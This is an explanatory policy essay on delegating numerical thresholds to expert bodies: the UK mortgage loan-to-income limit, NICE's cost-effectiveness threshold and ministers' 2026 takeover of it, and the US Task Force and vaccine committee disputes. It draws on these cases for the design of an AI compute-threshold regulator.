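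This committee can give binding directions to two regulators, the FCA and the Bank's own Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), but only with tools that Parliament has approved. The Treasury drafts an order describing a tool, and normally both Houses must vote for it before the committee can use it. The committee must also publish how it intends to use the tool. In 2015 Parliament approved tools for limiting homeowners' mortgages relative to their incomes and to the value of the property, and the following year it added tools for landlords' mortgages. The need for a vote in both Houses differs from the EU's procedure for delegated acts, under which a new rule passes if nobody objects.

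Once the committee has a tool, it chooses the number. It can also recommend a rule to the regulators, who must either adopt it or explain why they won't. Such a recommendation doesn't need a vote in Parliament.

The committee's goal is to protect and enhance the stability of the financial system. Subject to that, it must support the government's economic policy. It isn't supposed to do anything it thinks would significantly damage the financial sector's contribution to growth. The Chancellor can recommend matters for it to consider, and it must reply, saying what it will do or why it won't act. The law sets no numerical target for stability comparable to the 2 percent target for inflation, so the committee decides for itself how much stability is enough.

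### The 15 percent mortgage limit

In June 2014 the committee recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income should make up no more than 15 percent of any lender's new mortgages. The two regulators put the limit into effect that October. The committee wanted to prevent a build-up of household debt, because heavily indebted households cut their spending sharply in a downturn and so deepen it. The committee also recommended that lenders check that borrowers could cope with higher interest rates. It withdrew that recommendation in August 2022, according to the FCA's *The FPC's mortgage market recommendations*.

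The committee set the limit by recommendation months before Parliament approved its housing tools, and it has continued to use a recommendation since. It hasn't needed its power to issue directions, which is the power that requires parliamentary approval, so neither House has voted on Britain's most important mortgage threshold.

José-Luis Peydró and colleagues used the register of British mortgages to find out whom the limit affected. Lenders close to the limit made fewer loans that were large relative to income and charged more for them, especially to people on low incomes. Other lenders took over some of this business, but not the lending to people on low incomes. House prices then grew more slowly in the areas most affected. When prices weakened after the 2016 Brexit referendum, they held up better in those areas, and fewer low-income borrowers there defaulted. Some poorer families therefore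 couldn't buy, while others avoided a debt they might have defaulted on. The committee had no instructions on how to weigh these effects against each other.

By 2025 the limit was restricting lending more than the committee had intended. Many lenders stayed well below 15 percent to avoid breaching it by accident, and some had little interest in such loans, so the whole market was at around 10 percent. In July the committee recommended that individual lenders be free to exceed 15 percent as long as the whole market did not. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *High loan to income lending* (2026) explains that lenders could opt out of the individual limit immediately, while the regulators worked on permanent rules. The FCA's *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* confirms that the final policy keeps the market-wide limit.

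Lenders covered by the limit issue about 850,000 new mortgages a year, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026), and on average 76,000 of them have been at or above 4.5 times income. Fifteen percent of new mortgages would be 127,500, so the committee allowed about 51,500 more such loans a year without changing its threshold.

If the market goes above 15 percent, the regulators can tell the lenders above that level to cut back gradually. Under the April 2026 proposals, each would remove a fraction *f* of its excess every quarter:

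next quarter's share = current share − *f* × (current share − 15%)

With *f* at one fifth, a lender at 25 percent would go to 23 percent, then 21.4, and would still be at 19.1 percent after a year. Lenders below 15 percent could not go above it in the meantime. The regulators chose this gradual reduction to avoid sudden disruption, but it also rewards lenders that expand early, who would keep part of their larger share while others had to wait. The regulators also left *f* open, so officials would also have to decide how fast the correction went.

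Lenders and first-time buyers with good incomes gain most obviously. *Santander raises loan-to-income ratio to six times salary* (Loc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Santander began offering first-time buyers who earn at least £45,000 up to six times their salary, matching several competitors. At that salary the maximum loan is £270,000, compared with £202,500 at 4.5 times. Each one-point rise in the mortgage rate would cost the borrower up to 6 percent of gross income a year instead of 4.5 percent. Existing owners also gain if the extra borrowing raises house prices, at the expense of buyers who can't borrow more. If many borrowers get into trouble together, people who never took out a large mortgage may lose their jobs in the resulting recession.

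Elected politicians have influenced this from a distance. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), Healey asked the committee to "target improving access to home ownership without prejudicing financial stability", including through the mortgage limit. This is a public and legitimate way for a government to state a priority. But only the committee can say what would prejudice stability, and its members know that Healey, as Chancellor, appoints or helps to appoint most of them. When an MP asked in 2025 what the Treasury thought of the risk, the minister Lucy Rigby began her answer by noting that the committee sets the limit (Rigby (2025), in *Mortgages*).

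### Paul Tucker's tests for delegating power

Tucker spent more than thirty years at the Bank. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he set out when a democracy may give decisions to an agency insulated from everyday politics. He argues in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, that the best reason is to keep a promise that has wide public support but that politicians would be tempted to break. He doesn't think expertise is a sufficient reason, because experts could simply publish advice for politicians to follow or reject. His seven conditions are below, with an assessment of how far each of three decisions meets them.

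| Condition for delegation | Interest rates | Mortgage limit | AI compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Yes, 2% inflation | Only in general words | Only in general words |
| Public preferences about the purpose are broadly settled | Yes | Mostly | On avoiding catastrophe, but not on what to give up for it |
| Politicians would struggle to keep the promise themselves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
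| The tools should work, and experts outside the agency can judge them | Mostly | Probably | Many outside experts, but an unreliable tool |
| The agency makes no major choices about distribution or values | Disputed | Doubtful | Depends on the duties |
| The legislature can monitor the agency and the wider policy | Yes | Partly | Hard without a measure of success |
| Officials value their reputation enough to stick to the goal | Yes | Yes | Plausible |

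Tucker adds five rules for designing the agency. The law should give it a clear objective and defined powers. It should also say who makes decisions and by what procedure. The agency should publish the principles it will follow when it uses its discretion. It should disclose enough for the public to judge both its performance and the policy. The law should settle in advance who takes over in an emergency. Tucker also points out that a specific objective makes appointments less important, because a government can't easily change policy by choosing sympathetic members if they all have to aim for 2 percent inflation (slides for Tucker 2023; *Unelected Power*).

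Critics have concentrated on the fifth condition. Peter Dietsch, François Claveau and Clément Fontan argued in a 2018 book that central banks make distributive choices whether they admit it or not. Their main example was quantitative easing, in which a central bank creates money to buy bonds, raising the price of assets that mostly belong to the rich. The Bank of England's 2012 analysis found that the richest 5 percent of households held 40 percent of the financial assets whose value the policy had increased. The Bank replied that most people would have been worse off without the purchases, because the recession would have been deeper. That is probably true, but other policies might have ended the recession and benefited different people.

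Tucker accepts that an agency's decisions will have distributional effects, but argues that it can avoid choosing who should gain or lose. A committee that raises interest rates to bring inflation down hasn't decided that savers deserve more than borrowers, and elected politicians can compensate the losers through taxes and benefits. He wants the government and the central bank to agree on limits beforehand when effects and choices are harder to separate, as with large asset purchases. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* summarises the condition more strictly: agencies should limit even unintended effects on distribution.

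The distinction holds up reasonably well for interest rates, because the target leaves the rate-setting committee little room to favour anyone. It is much less convincing for the mortgage limit, because the goal of the committee that sets it doesn't imply 15 percent rather than 10 or 20. The choice of figure affects how many lower-income families can get a mortgage and how much risk of a severe recession everyone else faces. When a legislature states a goal in words rather than numbers, the agency that chooses the means also decides much of the goal.

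### An AI regulator without an inflation rate

Tucker's central reason for delegation applies to an AI threshold. The French and German requests to raise the EU's threshold to benefit national companies are the kind of pressure an insulated board could resist. Whether an AI threshold meets the fifth condition depends on what happens to a company above it. The board redistributes little if the company only has to file a safety plan, but if the company has to stop training, the board is deciding who may compete in one of the world's most valuable industries.

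The first condition is the hardest to meet, because AI safety has no agreed measure of success comparable to the inflation rate. Statisticians publish inflation every month, and anyone can compare it with the 2 percent target. If a year passes without an AI catastrophe, the threshold may have been right, far too low, or irrelevant. A catastrophe wouldn't prove the threshold wrong either, since even a well-chosen one can't prevent every disaster. The Bank learned within two years that its forecasts were wrong, but an AI board could be wrong for much longer without anyone being able to show it. Because the board's goal would be vague, a government could also change policy just by appointing different people.

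A legislature could give the board a narrower goal that people can check. Erben and colleagues want the EU's threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Parliament could adopt that range as a target and require the board to write an open letter whenever the count fell outside it, explaining why and how long a correction would take. Parliament would then have chosen the target, and everyone would know in advance when the board had to explain itself. But legislators would be holding the board to account only for how many models it watched, and it could meet the target even if the most dangerous model was a small one below the threshold.

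## The price limit for new medicines in England

Success is easier to measure in medicine than in AI safety. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) in England has to fund, and it compares each one's cost with the health it adds. From 2004 it treated £20,000 to £30,000 as the most the NHS should normally pay for an extra year of healthy life. NICE chose that range itself, and ministers had no power over it until March 2026, when the government took that power and raised the range under a trade deal with the United States.

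### The cost of a healthy year

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one, a year in a state people consider half as good counts as 0.5, and death counts as zero. The scores come from surveys in which members of the public judge descriptions of illness, for example by saying how many years of life they would give up to be well. NICE's *Changes to cost effectiveness threshold* (2025), a paper for its board, describes a new survey of 1,200 people whose results will replace data from the 1990s.

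When a company launches a medicine, NICE compares it with the treatment patients already get:

cost per QALY gained = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

Suppose people with a certain cancer live for two years on the current treatment and two and a half on a new medicine, which also leaves them feeling better.

| | Current treatment | New medicine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
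| Quality of life | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| QALYs (years × quality) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost per patient | £4,000 | £20,000 | £16,000 |

The medicine costs £32,000 per QALY gained (£16,000 ÷ 0.5). That is above the old range but inside the new one of £25,000 to £35,000.

A NICE committee usually recommends a medicine that costs less per QALY than the lower figure. If the cost is between the two figures, the committee considers how reliable the evidence is and whether the calculation leaves out any benefits. It requires a stronger case if the cost is above the upper figure. The company can also cut its price. A discount of £1,000 per patient would bring this medicine down to £30,000 per QALY, so the threshold works as a price limit even though NICE doesn't set prices. NICE recommends 91 percent of the medicines it assesses, and the NHS must then normally fund them within three months.

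### A range taken from past decisions

NICE had no explicit threshold when it opened in 1999, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025). It adopted the range in 2004 because it matched what its committees had been accepting and seemed a workable compromise between affordability and access. NICE's chair, Michael Rawlins, and his colleague Anthony Culyer admitted in the *BMJ* that year that there was no empirical basis for choosing a figure. They also gave slightly different numbers, writing that NICE would need special reasons to accept a medicine above £25,000 to £35,000. In 2008 the House of Commons Health Committee complained that the range was not based on research and had no direct link to the NHS budget. The committee wanted an independent body to set the threshold, but no government created one.

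The range stayed the same for 22 years while consumer prices rose by roughly three quarters, so its real value fell by more than 40 percent. The rule became stricter without anyone deciding that it should. NICE's board could have raised the range at any time, but the NHS would have had to cover the extra spending. Lowering it would have kept out medicines that patients wanted.

Ministers and NICE eased the pressure by making exceptions. From 2009 NICE accepted up to about £50,000 per QALY for some treatments that extended the lives of dying patients, and in 2022 it replaced this with extra weight for severe diseases. In 2011 the government set up a Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for medicines NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. The fund had cost £1.27 billion by 2016, and Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues found good evidence of longer survival for only 18 of the 47 uses they examined. From 2019 the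 government also promised in its pricing agreement with the drug industry to leave the standard range unchanged, although setting the range was formally NICE's responsibility.

### What the NHS gives up

The right threshold depends on what the NHS would otherwise do with the money. Its budget is fixed in any one year, so paying for a new medicine means doing less of something else, such as hiring nurses or shortening waiting lists. Karl Claxton of the University of York and colleagues published an estimate of that loss in 2015.

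Claxton's team used data on how much 152 local NHS bodies spent in each of 23 areas, such as cancer and heart disease. They first estimated how much a larger total budget raised spending in each area, and then how much the extra spending reduced deaths. Places with sicker people tend to have both higher spending and more deaths, so a simple comparison would have made treatment look useless. The team corrected for this with instrumental variables, a technique that uses only the differences in spending that come from causes unrelated to local health. Finally, they converted the deaths avoided into QALYs, assuming that money which reduces deaths from a disease also reduces the suffering it causes in about the same proportion.

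Their central estimate was £12,936 per QALY, and they put the chance that the true figure was below £20,000 at 89 percent. At that rate, the £16,000 spent on one patient's medicine in the example above would have produced about 1.2 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS, more than twice the 0.5 that the patient gained.

Economists at the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation founded by the drug industry, objected that much of this result came from the last step, which relied on little data. Mental health care, for instance, mostly improves lives without changing death rates, so the study had to infer its benefits. NICE's chief executive, Andrew Dillon, said such a low threshold would shut out most new treatments. Another objection is that today's price overstates a medicine's long-run cost, because medicines become cheap when their patents expire, while patients go on benefiting.

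These are fair criticisms of the exact figure. They do less to justify the old range, because the true figure would have to be more than twice the estimate to reach £30,000. Later studies from York gave £5,000 to £15,000, but they used similar methods, so they aren't independent confirmation. In 2024 Huseyin Naci and colleagues applied a figure of £15,000 per QALY to the medicines NICE had recommended between 2000 and 2020. The medicines had added about 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money spent on existing NHS services would have added 5 million.

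So the best available research suggested the threshold was too high, while inflation and the drug industry's complaints were reasons to raise it. NICE knew about Claxton's estimate and kept its range.

### Reasons, appeals and a council of citizens

No one had voted for NICE's threshold, so NICE relied on its procedures for legitimacy. It publishes the reasons for each recommendation and takes evidence from patients and doctors, and its committees include lay members. Companies, patient groups and professional bodies can appeal to a panel if they think a committee acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached an unreasonable conclusion from the evidence. The panel can send the decision back to the committee.

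In 2002 NICE also set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to advise it on questions of value. The council heard from experts, debated for two or three days at a time and wrote a report. Asked about age in 2003, it concluded that NICE shouldn't value health more highly at some ages than at others, and that age should count only where it affects how well a treatment works. NICE adopted this. In 2006 most members supported a "rule of rescue", which would let the NHS pay more to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE declined, because the patients who would lose the money are just as real, even though they can't be identified. In 2008 NICE asked the council when a committee might go above the usual range, but not whether the range itself was right. Members approved a long list of circumstances.

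NICE let the council lapse in the second half of the 2010s and later replaced it with NICE Listens, which recruits a new group for each question. The council had given NICE the public's considered views on hard questions, but it had no power of its own, and NICE chose the questions.

In the 1990s, when American health insurers were refusing treatments, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a test for decisions like NICE's. They thought people would never agree on principles for rationing care, but might accept a fair process. Their test, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions. The decision-maker must publish its reasons. Those reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money. People must be able to challenge decisions and have them revised in light of new evidence. Finally,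 someone must enforce the other three conditions.

NICE's recommendations on individual medicines do well on this test. Secret discounts limit publicity, but the courts have enforced openness at least once. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had acted unfairly by refusing to give the company Eisai a working copy of the economic model behind its restrictions on Alzheimer's drugs.

The range does much worse. NICE published it, but the main reason for it was that past committees had decided that way, which is little explanation for a patient who has been refused a medicine. A company could appeal against the estimate that its medicine cost £32,000 per QALY, but not against the rule that £32,000 was too much. NICE was much more open about the decisions that drew on its expertise than about the value judgment they all depended on.

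### Ministers take over the number

The government announced the outline of its deal with the United States on 1 December 2025. Eight days later it opened a consultation on letting the Health Secretary set the threshold.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 to 13 January 2026 | Public consultation |
| 2 March 2026 | A minister signs the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 |
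| 3 March | The government presents them to Parliament |
| 24 March | The regulations take effect |
| 31 March | NICE's method changes |
| 2 April | The two governments publish the full text of the deal |
| 27 April | Parliament's period for objecting ends |

The dates for the regulations come from the UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026), and the UK government dates the change in method to 31 March. The new range is £25,000 to £35,000, and NICE applies it to both new and ongoing appraisals. A later Health Secretary can change it again by issuing another direction.

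Ministers can set the threshold for medicines and for treatments of very rare diseases, but they can't tell NICE which medicines to recommend. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) says that NICE will continue to choose its other methods independently. The regulations also removed NICE's duty to consult on changes that follow from a direction. Of the 203 people and organisations that answered the consultation, 76 percent opposed removing it. The government replied that NICE could not "meaningfully consult" on a number that ministers had already chosen.

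Britain had also promised in the trade deal to adopt a new questionnaire for scoring quality of life (Office of the US Trade Representative, 2026). NICE's board paper of December 2025 shows that NICE was already working on the questionnaire and planned to consult on it in 2026. The government had therefore promised the result of a consultation that NICE had not yet held, on a method that the government itself described as NICE's responsibility.

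Parliament never voted on the regulations. *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, by the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, explains that such rules become law when a minister signs them, and that either House can cancel them within about 40 days. On 17 March a House of Lords committee complained that the government had not explained the policy well enough. In April the joint committee, which checks whether ministers use their powers properly, reported the regulations for an unexpected use of the 2012 act they were based on. It raised that objection only four times among the 1,324 instruments it examined that session. Members of both Houses tabled motions to cancel the regulations, but these lapsed when the session ended on 29 April. In June the Labour MP John McDonnell (2026) tabled another, which 18 MPs signed.

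### An elected government and a trade negotiation

The government has a good argument for taking the power. The threshold determines how much public money goes to new medicines instead of other care, and ministers answer to voters for the NHS budget. The new arrangement also has a respectable precedent, since ministers already set the Bank of England's inflation target and let experts decide how to meet it. The old range had no scientific basis that political control could corrupt. NICE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) accepts that the government decides how much to spend on health and that the threshold reflects this choice.

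The government was less convincing about why the law had to change. The Department of Health and Social Care's consultation document, *Changes to NICE regulations*, claimed there was "no clear mechanism for amending the threshold". The department's own impact assessment, dated the day the consultation opened, said NICE's board could amend it. But the board would have had to justify a change by its effects on health and social care, and could not have raised the threshold to avoid tariffs or attract investment. The government wanted to raise it for those reasons, so it needed a new power.

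Critics object mainly to how ministers used the power. Under the deal with the United States, the NHS will pay 25 percent more for new medicines and Britain will double its spending on them, from 0.3 to 0.6 percent of GDP, by 2036. In return, British medicines enter the United States free of certain tariffs until January 2029, as long as the major British companies keep their own agreements with Washington. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in USTR's *Successful Conclusion of the United States–United Kingdom Arrangement on Pharmaceutical Pricing* (2026) that the aim was to spare American patients from carrying the cost of research. Dearden accused ministers of putting Trump and the drug companies before patients, and announced a court case, in *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (2026). Salud y Fármacos' *Activistas presentan una impugnación legal por «apropiación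 ilegal de poder»* (2026) reports that campaigners have filed the case and call the change an unlawful seizure of power.

Trade is a legitimate concern for an elected government. James Murray (2026), the Health Secretary, told MPs that Britain would almost certainly have faced significant tariffs without the deal, and that companies had paused or withdrawn nearly £2 billion of investment before it. If companies also launched fewer medicines in Britain, patients would be worse off. These reasons support some concession to the drug industry, but they don't show that £25,000 to £35,000 is the right range. The OHE considered the change a step in the right direction, but asked in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* whether any evidence supported the figures and how ministers would calculate the next ones.

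The government has made that hard to answer. It gave no costs in its impact assessment for the regulations, reasoning that only a later direction would create any. When an MP asked for the assessment of the new threshold, Ahmed (2026), in *Drugs*, replied that there were no plans to publish it because it contained commercially sensitive information. When another MP asked how Parliament and the public would scrutinise changes to the threshold, Ahmed (2026), in *Medical Treatments*, cited letters to two committee chairs and a statement on 13 April, two weeks after the new range took effect.

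Ministers did little better on Daniels and Sabin's test than NICE had in 2004. They gave a general reason but withheld the analysis behind the limit. People will dispute whether tariffs are a relevant reason for a rule about patients, and nobody has a right to appeal against the limit. The main improvement is that voters can remove a government but could not remove NICE's board. That power is weakened because the spending promises run to 2036 and will bind the winners of later elections unless they end the deal, which takes six months' notice.

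### Who pays for the higher range

Murray put the cost of the deal at about £1 billion in England over the current spending period, mostly from the higher threshold and the new questionnaire. That is small beside the £29 billion real-terms increase due in the NHS's annual budget over the whole period. But the government agreed the deal after it had settled the health budget, so for now the money appears to come from funds the NHS could have used elsewhere.

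If the NHS spent the whole £1 billion on medicines at £30,000 per QALY, patients would gain about 33,000 QALYs. At Claxton's estimate, other NHS services would have produced about 77,000 with the same money, leaving a net loss of 44,000. His figure is in old prices, and if the NHS now has to spend £20,000 to produce a QALY, the loss falls to about 17,000. Both figures probably understate the loss, because companies can now charge more for medicines that NICE would have approved anyway, and that part of the money buys no extra health.

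The long-term cost is much less certain. Britain's GDP is about £3 trillion, so an extra 0.3 percent is roughly £9 billion a year. Murray rejected outside estimates of £9 billion and £14 billion because they assume that spending would otherwise have stayed at 0.3 percent of GDP, although it has tended to rise as new treatments arrive. He is right that the deal didn't cause all of the increase, but he gave no forecast of spending without it, so nobody outside government can work out how much it caused. The chairs of six parliamentary committees have asked the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, to investigate, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS*.

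Murray also rejected estimates of extra deaths because they assume that the money would come from cuts to frontline services. Future budgets may cover the cost, which would then fall on taxpayers or other public services. But patients can lose even without cuts if the NHS spends budget growth on higher prices instead of treating more people. The Nuffield Trust's *We need transparency about diverted NHS funds under US trade agreement* (2026) also criticises the diversion of money, but acknowledges that some patients will welcome the new drugs.

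The gains are easier to see. By July NICE had recommended nine medicines that it would probably have rejected under the old range, including one for a brain tumour that affects children as young as 12. It had expected only three to five more a year. In November the industry's trade association estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). These patients and the companies that supply them know what the higher threshold is worth to them, but people who wait longer for an operation because of it will never know the reason, so they are unlikely to lobby a minister to lower it.

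## American vaccine and preventive-care panels

The recommendations of two expert panels determine what US health insurers must cover. The Preventive Services Task Force grades services such as cancer screening, and the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommends vaccines. The US health secretary needed no new law to take control of the panels because he could already replace their members, whereas British ministers had to change the law before they could set NICE's threshold. In June 2025 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed the whole vaccine committee. Later that month the Supreme Court upheld the Task Force's powers because the secretary controls it.

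### From a panel's vote to free treatment

The Task Force could only give advice when the health department created it in 1984. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, gave the Task Force's grades legal force. The U.S. Code's *Coverage of preventive health services* (2010) requires private health plans to pay in full for any service that the Task Force grades A or B, and for any vaccine that the committee recommends for the patient. About 150 million people have plans that must comply.

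The B grade is a threshold stated in words. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025) describes an A as high certainty of a substantial net benefit, and a B as at least moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit. Congress chose B as the minimum grade, and the Task Force decides which services meet it. More than 40 services have an A or B, including diabetes screening and nicotine patches. The Task Force doesn't consider cost when it grades a service, so it applies no price limit like NICE's.

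| Step | Task Force | Vaccine committee |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The secretary appoints 16 volunteers to four-year terms | The secretary appoints the members |
| Evidence | Members review studies, publish a draft and take comments | Members review studies and debate them in public |
| Vote | A grade from A to D, or "I" for insufficient evidence | A recommendation for particular ages or groups |
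| Official approval | Not required, but the secretary can block a grade | The CDC's director must adopt the recommendation |
| Free coverage | From the first plan year that begins at least a year later | The same, counted from the director's decision |

Suppose the Task Force gives a new test a B grade on 10 March 2027. KFF's *Preventive Services Covered by Private Health Plans under the Affordable Care Act* explains that the grade counts as issued on the last day of the month. Plans must cover the test in plan years that begin on or after 31 March 2028, so a plan that follows the calendar year must start on 1 January 2029, nearly 22 months after the vote. During the pandemic, Congress cut the wait to 15 business days for coronavirus vaccines and services.

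Under a 1993 law, the federal government also buys the vaccines on the vaccine committee's list for children who are uninsured, on Medicaid (the public insurance programme for people on low incomes) or in certain other groups. These groups make up about half of American children. Since 2023, Medicare's drug plans and Medicaid have had to cover the adult vaccines the committee recommends. States refer to its recommendations in rules on school entry and on which vaccines pharmacists may give. The Association of State and Territorial Health Officials counted nearly 600 such laws and regulations.

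### Laws that adopt judgments nobody has made yet

Congress defined the free services through what lawyers call dynamic incorporation, in which a law refers to another body's decisions and automatically adopts every later version. A static reference adopts only the version that exists when the law passes. Congress could have listed the services in the act itself, but the list would soon have been out of date as medicine advanced.

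HIV prevention shows the advantage. American regulators approved the first preventive drug in 2012, two years after the Affordable Care Act passed. The Task Force gave such drugs an A grade in June 2019, and most plans had to provide them free by January 2021, with no vote needed in Congress.

Dynamic incorporation also spares legislators from deciding about one disease at a time, which they find hard to do calmly. In November 2009, while Congress was debating the act, the Task Force stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties. After a public outcry, and before the Task Force's grades had become binding, legislators added a clause requiring insurers to disregard that recommendation and use the previous one. Fifteen years later the Task Force itself recommended screening from age 40, though this doesn't prove that Congress had read the earlier evidence better.

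The disadvantage is that legislators commit to a panel's recommendations without knowing what they will be. If the panel's members change, the same words in the statute can impose different duties. State legislatures took a larger risk than Congress did, because they tied their laws to a federal committee they could neither appoint nor instruct. An AI law that covered every model a named panel judged dangerous would stay current in the same way, but it would depend just as heavily on who chose the panel.

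### Kennedy v. Braidwood Management

Braidwood Management, which runs a health and wellness centre and insures about 70 people, sued over the coverage rules along with other objectors. It wanted to exclude certain drugs and charge its employees for other services. It won an exemption from covering HIV prevention drugs through a separate religious claim, but its constitutional argument threatened free coverage for everyone.

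The Constitution requires the president to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, the government's most senior, or "principal," officers. Congress may let a department head appoint "inferior" officers alone. An officer is inferior if a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises their work. The Affordable Care Act requires the Task Force to be "independent" and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. Braidwood argued that nobody could supervise such a body, so its members were principal officers and held office unlawfully because the Senate had never confirmed them. A federal appeals court agreed in 2024.

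President Biden's administration defended the Task Force, and President Trump's continued the defence. On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for the government by six votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, relied on two powers of the secretary:

- The secretary can dismiss members at any time, because no statute restricts this. The word "independent" isn't clear enough to protect them. It mainly means that members must not act for the universities, hospitals and associations they come from.
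- The secretary can review a recommendation and block it during the wait of at least a year before it binds insurers.

Kavanaugh also wrote that a secretary who dislikes a recommendation can ask the Task Force to withdraw it, replace the members who refuse, and then put the request to the new panel. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, accused the majority of turning an independent body into one the secretary controls.

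The ruling preserved free screening for millions of people, but to win it, defenders of the coverage requirements had to show that the Task Force was less independent than its statute suggested. United States of Care's *Ensuring Access to Preventive Care Under Private Insurance* (2026) concludes that the requirements survived but the panels' scientific authority is at risk.

Kavanaugh is right that someone who answers to an elected president should be responsible for a rule that binds private companies. He wrote that the Task Force's structure "preserves both expertise and accountability." But a secretary who can keep replacing members until they agree gets little expertise from their vote, because it no longer shows what independent specialists think.

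The power to review decisions can be separated from the power to dismiss the people who make them. The opinion cites an earlier case in which the Court treated patent judges as inferior officers. The government could dismiss those judges only for cause, but a superior could review their decisions. Congress could probably protect the Task Force in the same way, so that a secretary could reject a grade and take responsibility for doing so, but couldn't dismiss the people who gave it. The opinion notes that Congress already protects members of certain research ethics boards in the same health service. The wider dispute over removing the heads of independent agencies makes any such protection less certain.

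### Seventeen dismissals

Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine committee on 9 June 2025 and named eight replacements two days later. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026) records the changes that followed. Several moved a vaccine to "shared clinical decision-making", meaning the patient and doctor decide case by case.

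| Date | Main change | Did the committee vote? | After the March 2026 court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ended the COVID-19 recommendation for pregnant women and made vaccination of children a case-by-case decision | No | In effect |
| June 2025 | Rejected flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative, and recommended a new antibody against RSV, a lung infection, for infants | Yes | Suspended |
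| September 2025 | Made COVID-19 vaccination a case-by-case decision for adults and children | Yes | Suspended |
| December 2025 | Made hepatitis B vaccination of newborns a case-by-case decision unless the mother tests positive | Yes | Suspended |
| January 2026 | Reduced the number of vaccines recommended for every child | No | Suspended |

These changes mostly didn't affect free coverage, since insurers must also pay for vaccines in the case-by-case category. They affected medical practice more. Doctors offer a routine vaccine to everyone, but a case-by-case recommendation requires a conversation first. In some states, it also limited which vaccines pharmacists could give without a prescription.

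The CDC's director should have been a second check, because a committee vote takes effect only if the director adopts it. The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez as director in July 2025, and the administration dismissed her within a month. She told senators that Kennedy had demanded she approve the committee's recommendations in advance, which he denied. Jim O'Neill, Kennedy's deputy, became acting director. In January 2026 he approved the new childhood schedule without consulting the committee, even though Kennedy had chosen its members. The schedule cut the number of diseases covered by universal recommendations from 17 to 11.

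### A committee that cannot meet

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, suspended the January schedule, 13 appointments and every vote the new members had taken. His order was preliminary, based on his view that the groups would probably win at trial.

Murphy relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to be balanced. According to *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), he assessed the appointees one by one and suspended 13 of the 15. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Murphy concluded Kennedy had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people.

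The 1972 law governs advisory bodies, so the doctors' groups had to play down the committee's power. When Murphy asked whether the Braidwood ruling had taken the committee outside the law, the groups answered that it was still mainly advisory, because its recommendations don't affect coverage until the CDC's director adopts them. Congress exempted the Task Force from the law and requires only that its members have "appropriate expertise". The Task Force's votes bind insurers more directly than the committee's do, but it has a weaker legal safeguard against one-sided membership.

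The order restored most of the January 2025 schedule, but it also suspended the recommendation for the new RSV antibody, which few doctors objected to, and left the antibody's coverage unclear. The committee had too few members left to meet, because the court could suspend bad appointments but could not appoint replacements. Reuters' *COVID shots, newer vaccines in limbo* described the updated autumn COVID-19 vaccines as the biggest uncertainty, because the committee normally reviews them in June.

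When the appeals court heard the case on 6 October, the committee had not met since the ruling. The government had appealed only against the block on the appointments, so the old votes and the January schedule stay suspended for now even if the court lifts that block. Chief Judge David Barron doubted that Murphy had explained his legal basis for the block.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the health department can issue new recommendations without violating Murphy's order, so Kennedy can still try again. A new charter for the committee, published in May, broadens the expertise that members may have and puts more emphasis on vaccine safety. An executive order that month directed the CDC and the committee to review the January schedule and take steps to update the recommendations for children.

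The Task Force has changed in a similar way, but more slowly. In May 2026 Kennedy dismissed two of its leaders, and on 17 September he named eight new members, half its usual number. By then the Task Force, which normally meets three times a year, had not met for a year, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026). The American Medical Association called the new slate "a significant departure" from the panel's traditional membership and insisted that primary care keep a strong voice in its work. The law doesn't apply to services without a grade, so if the panel never meets, those services stay excluded without the secretary having to reject any grade.

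### Other lists

Doctors, states and insurers responded by turning to other authorities. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule, which kept the vaccines the CDC had downgraded. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, and several north-eastern states did much the same. By early 2026 more than half the states had departed from at least some of the federal recommendations.

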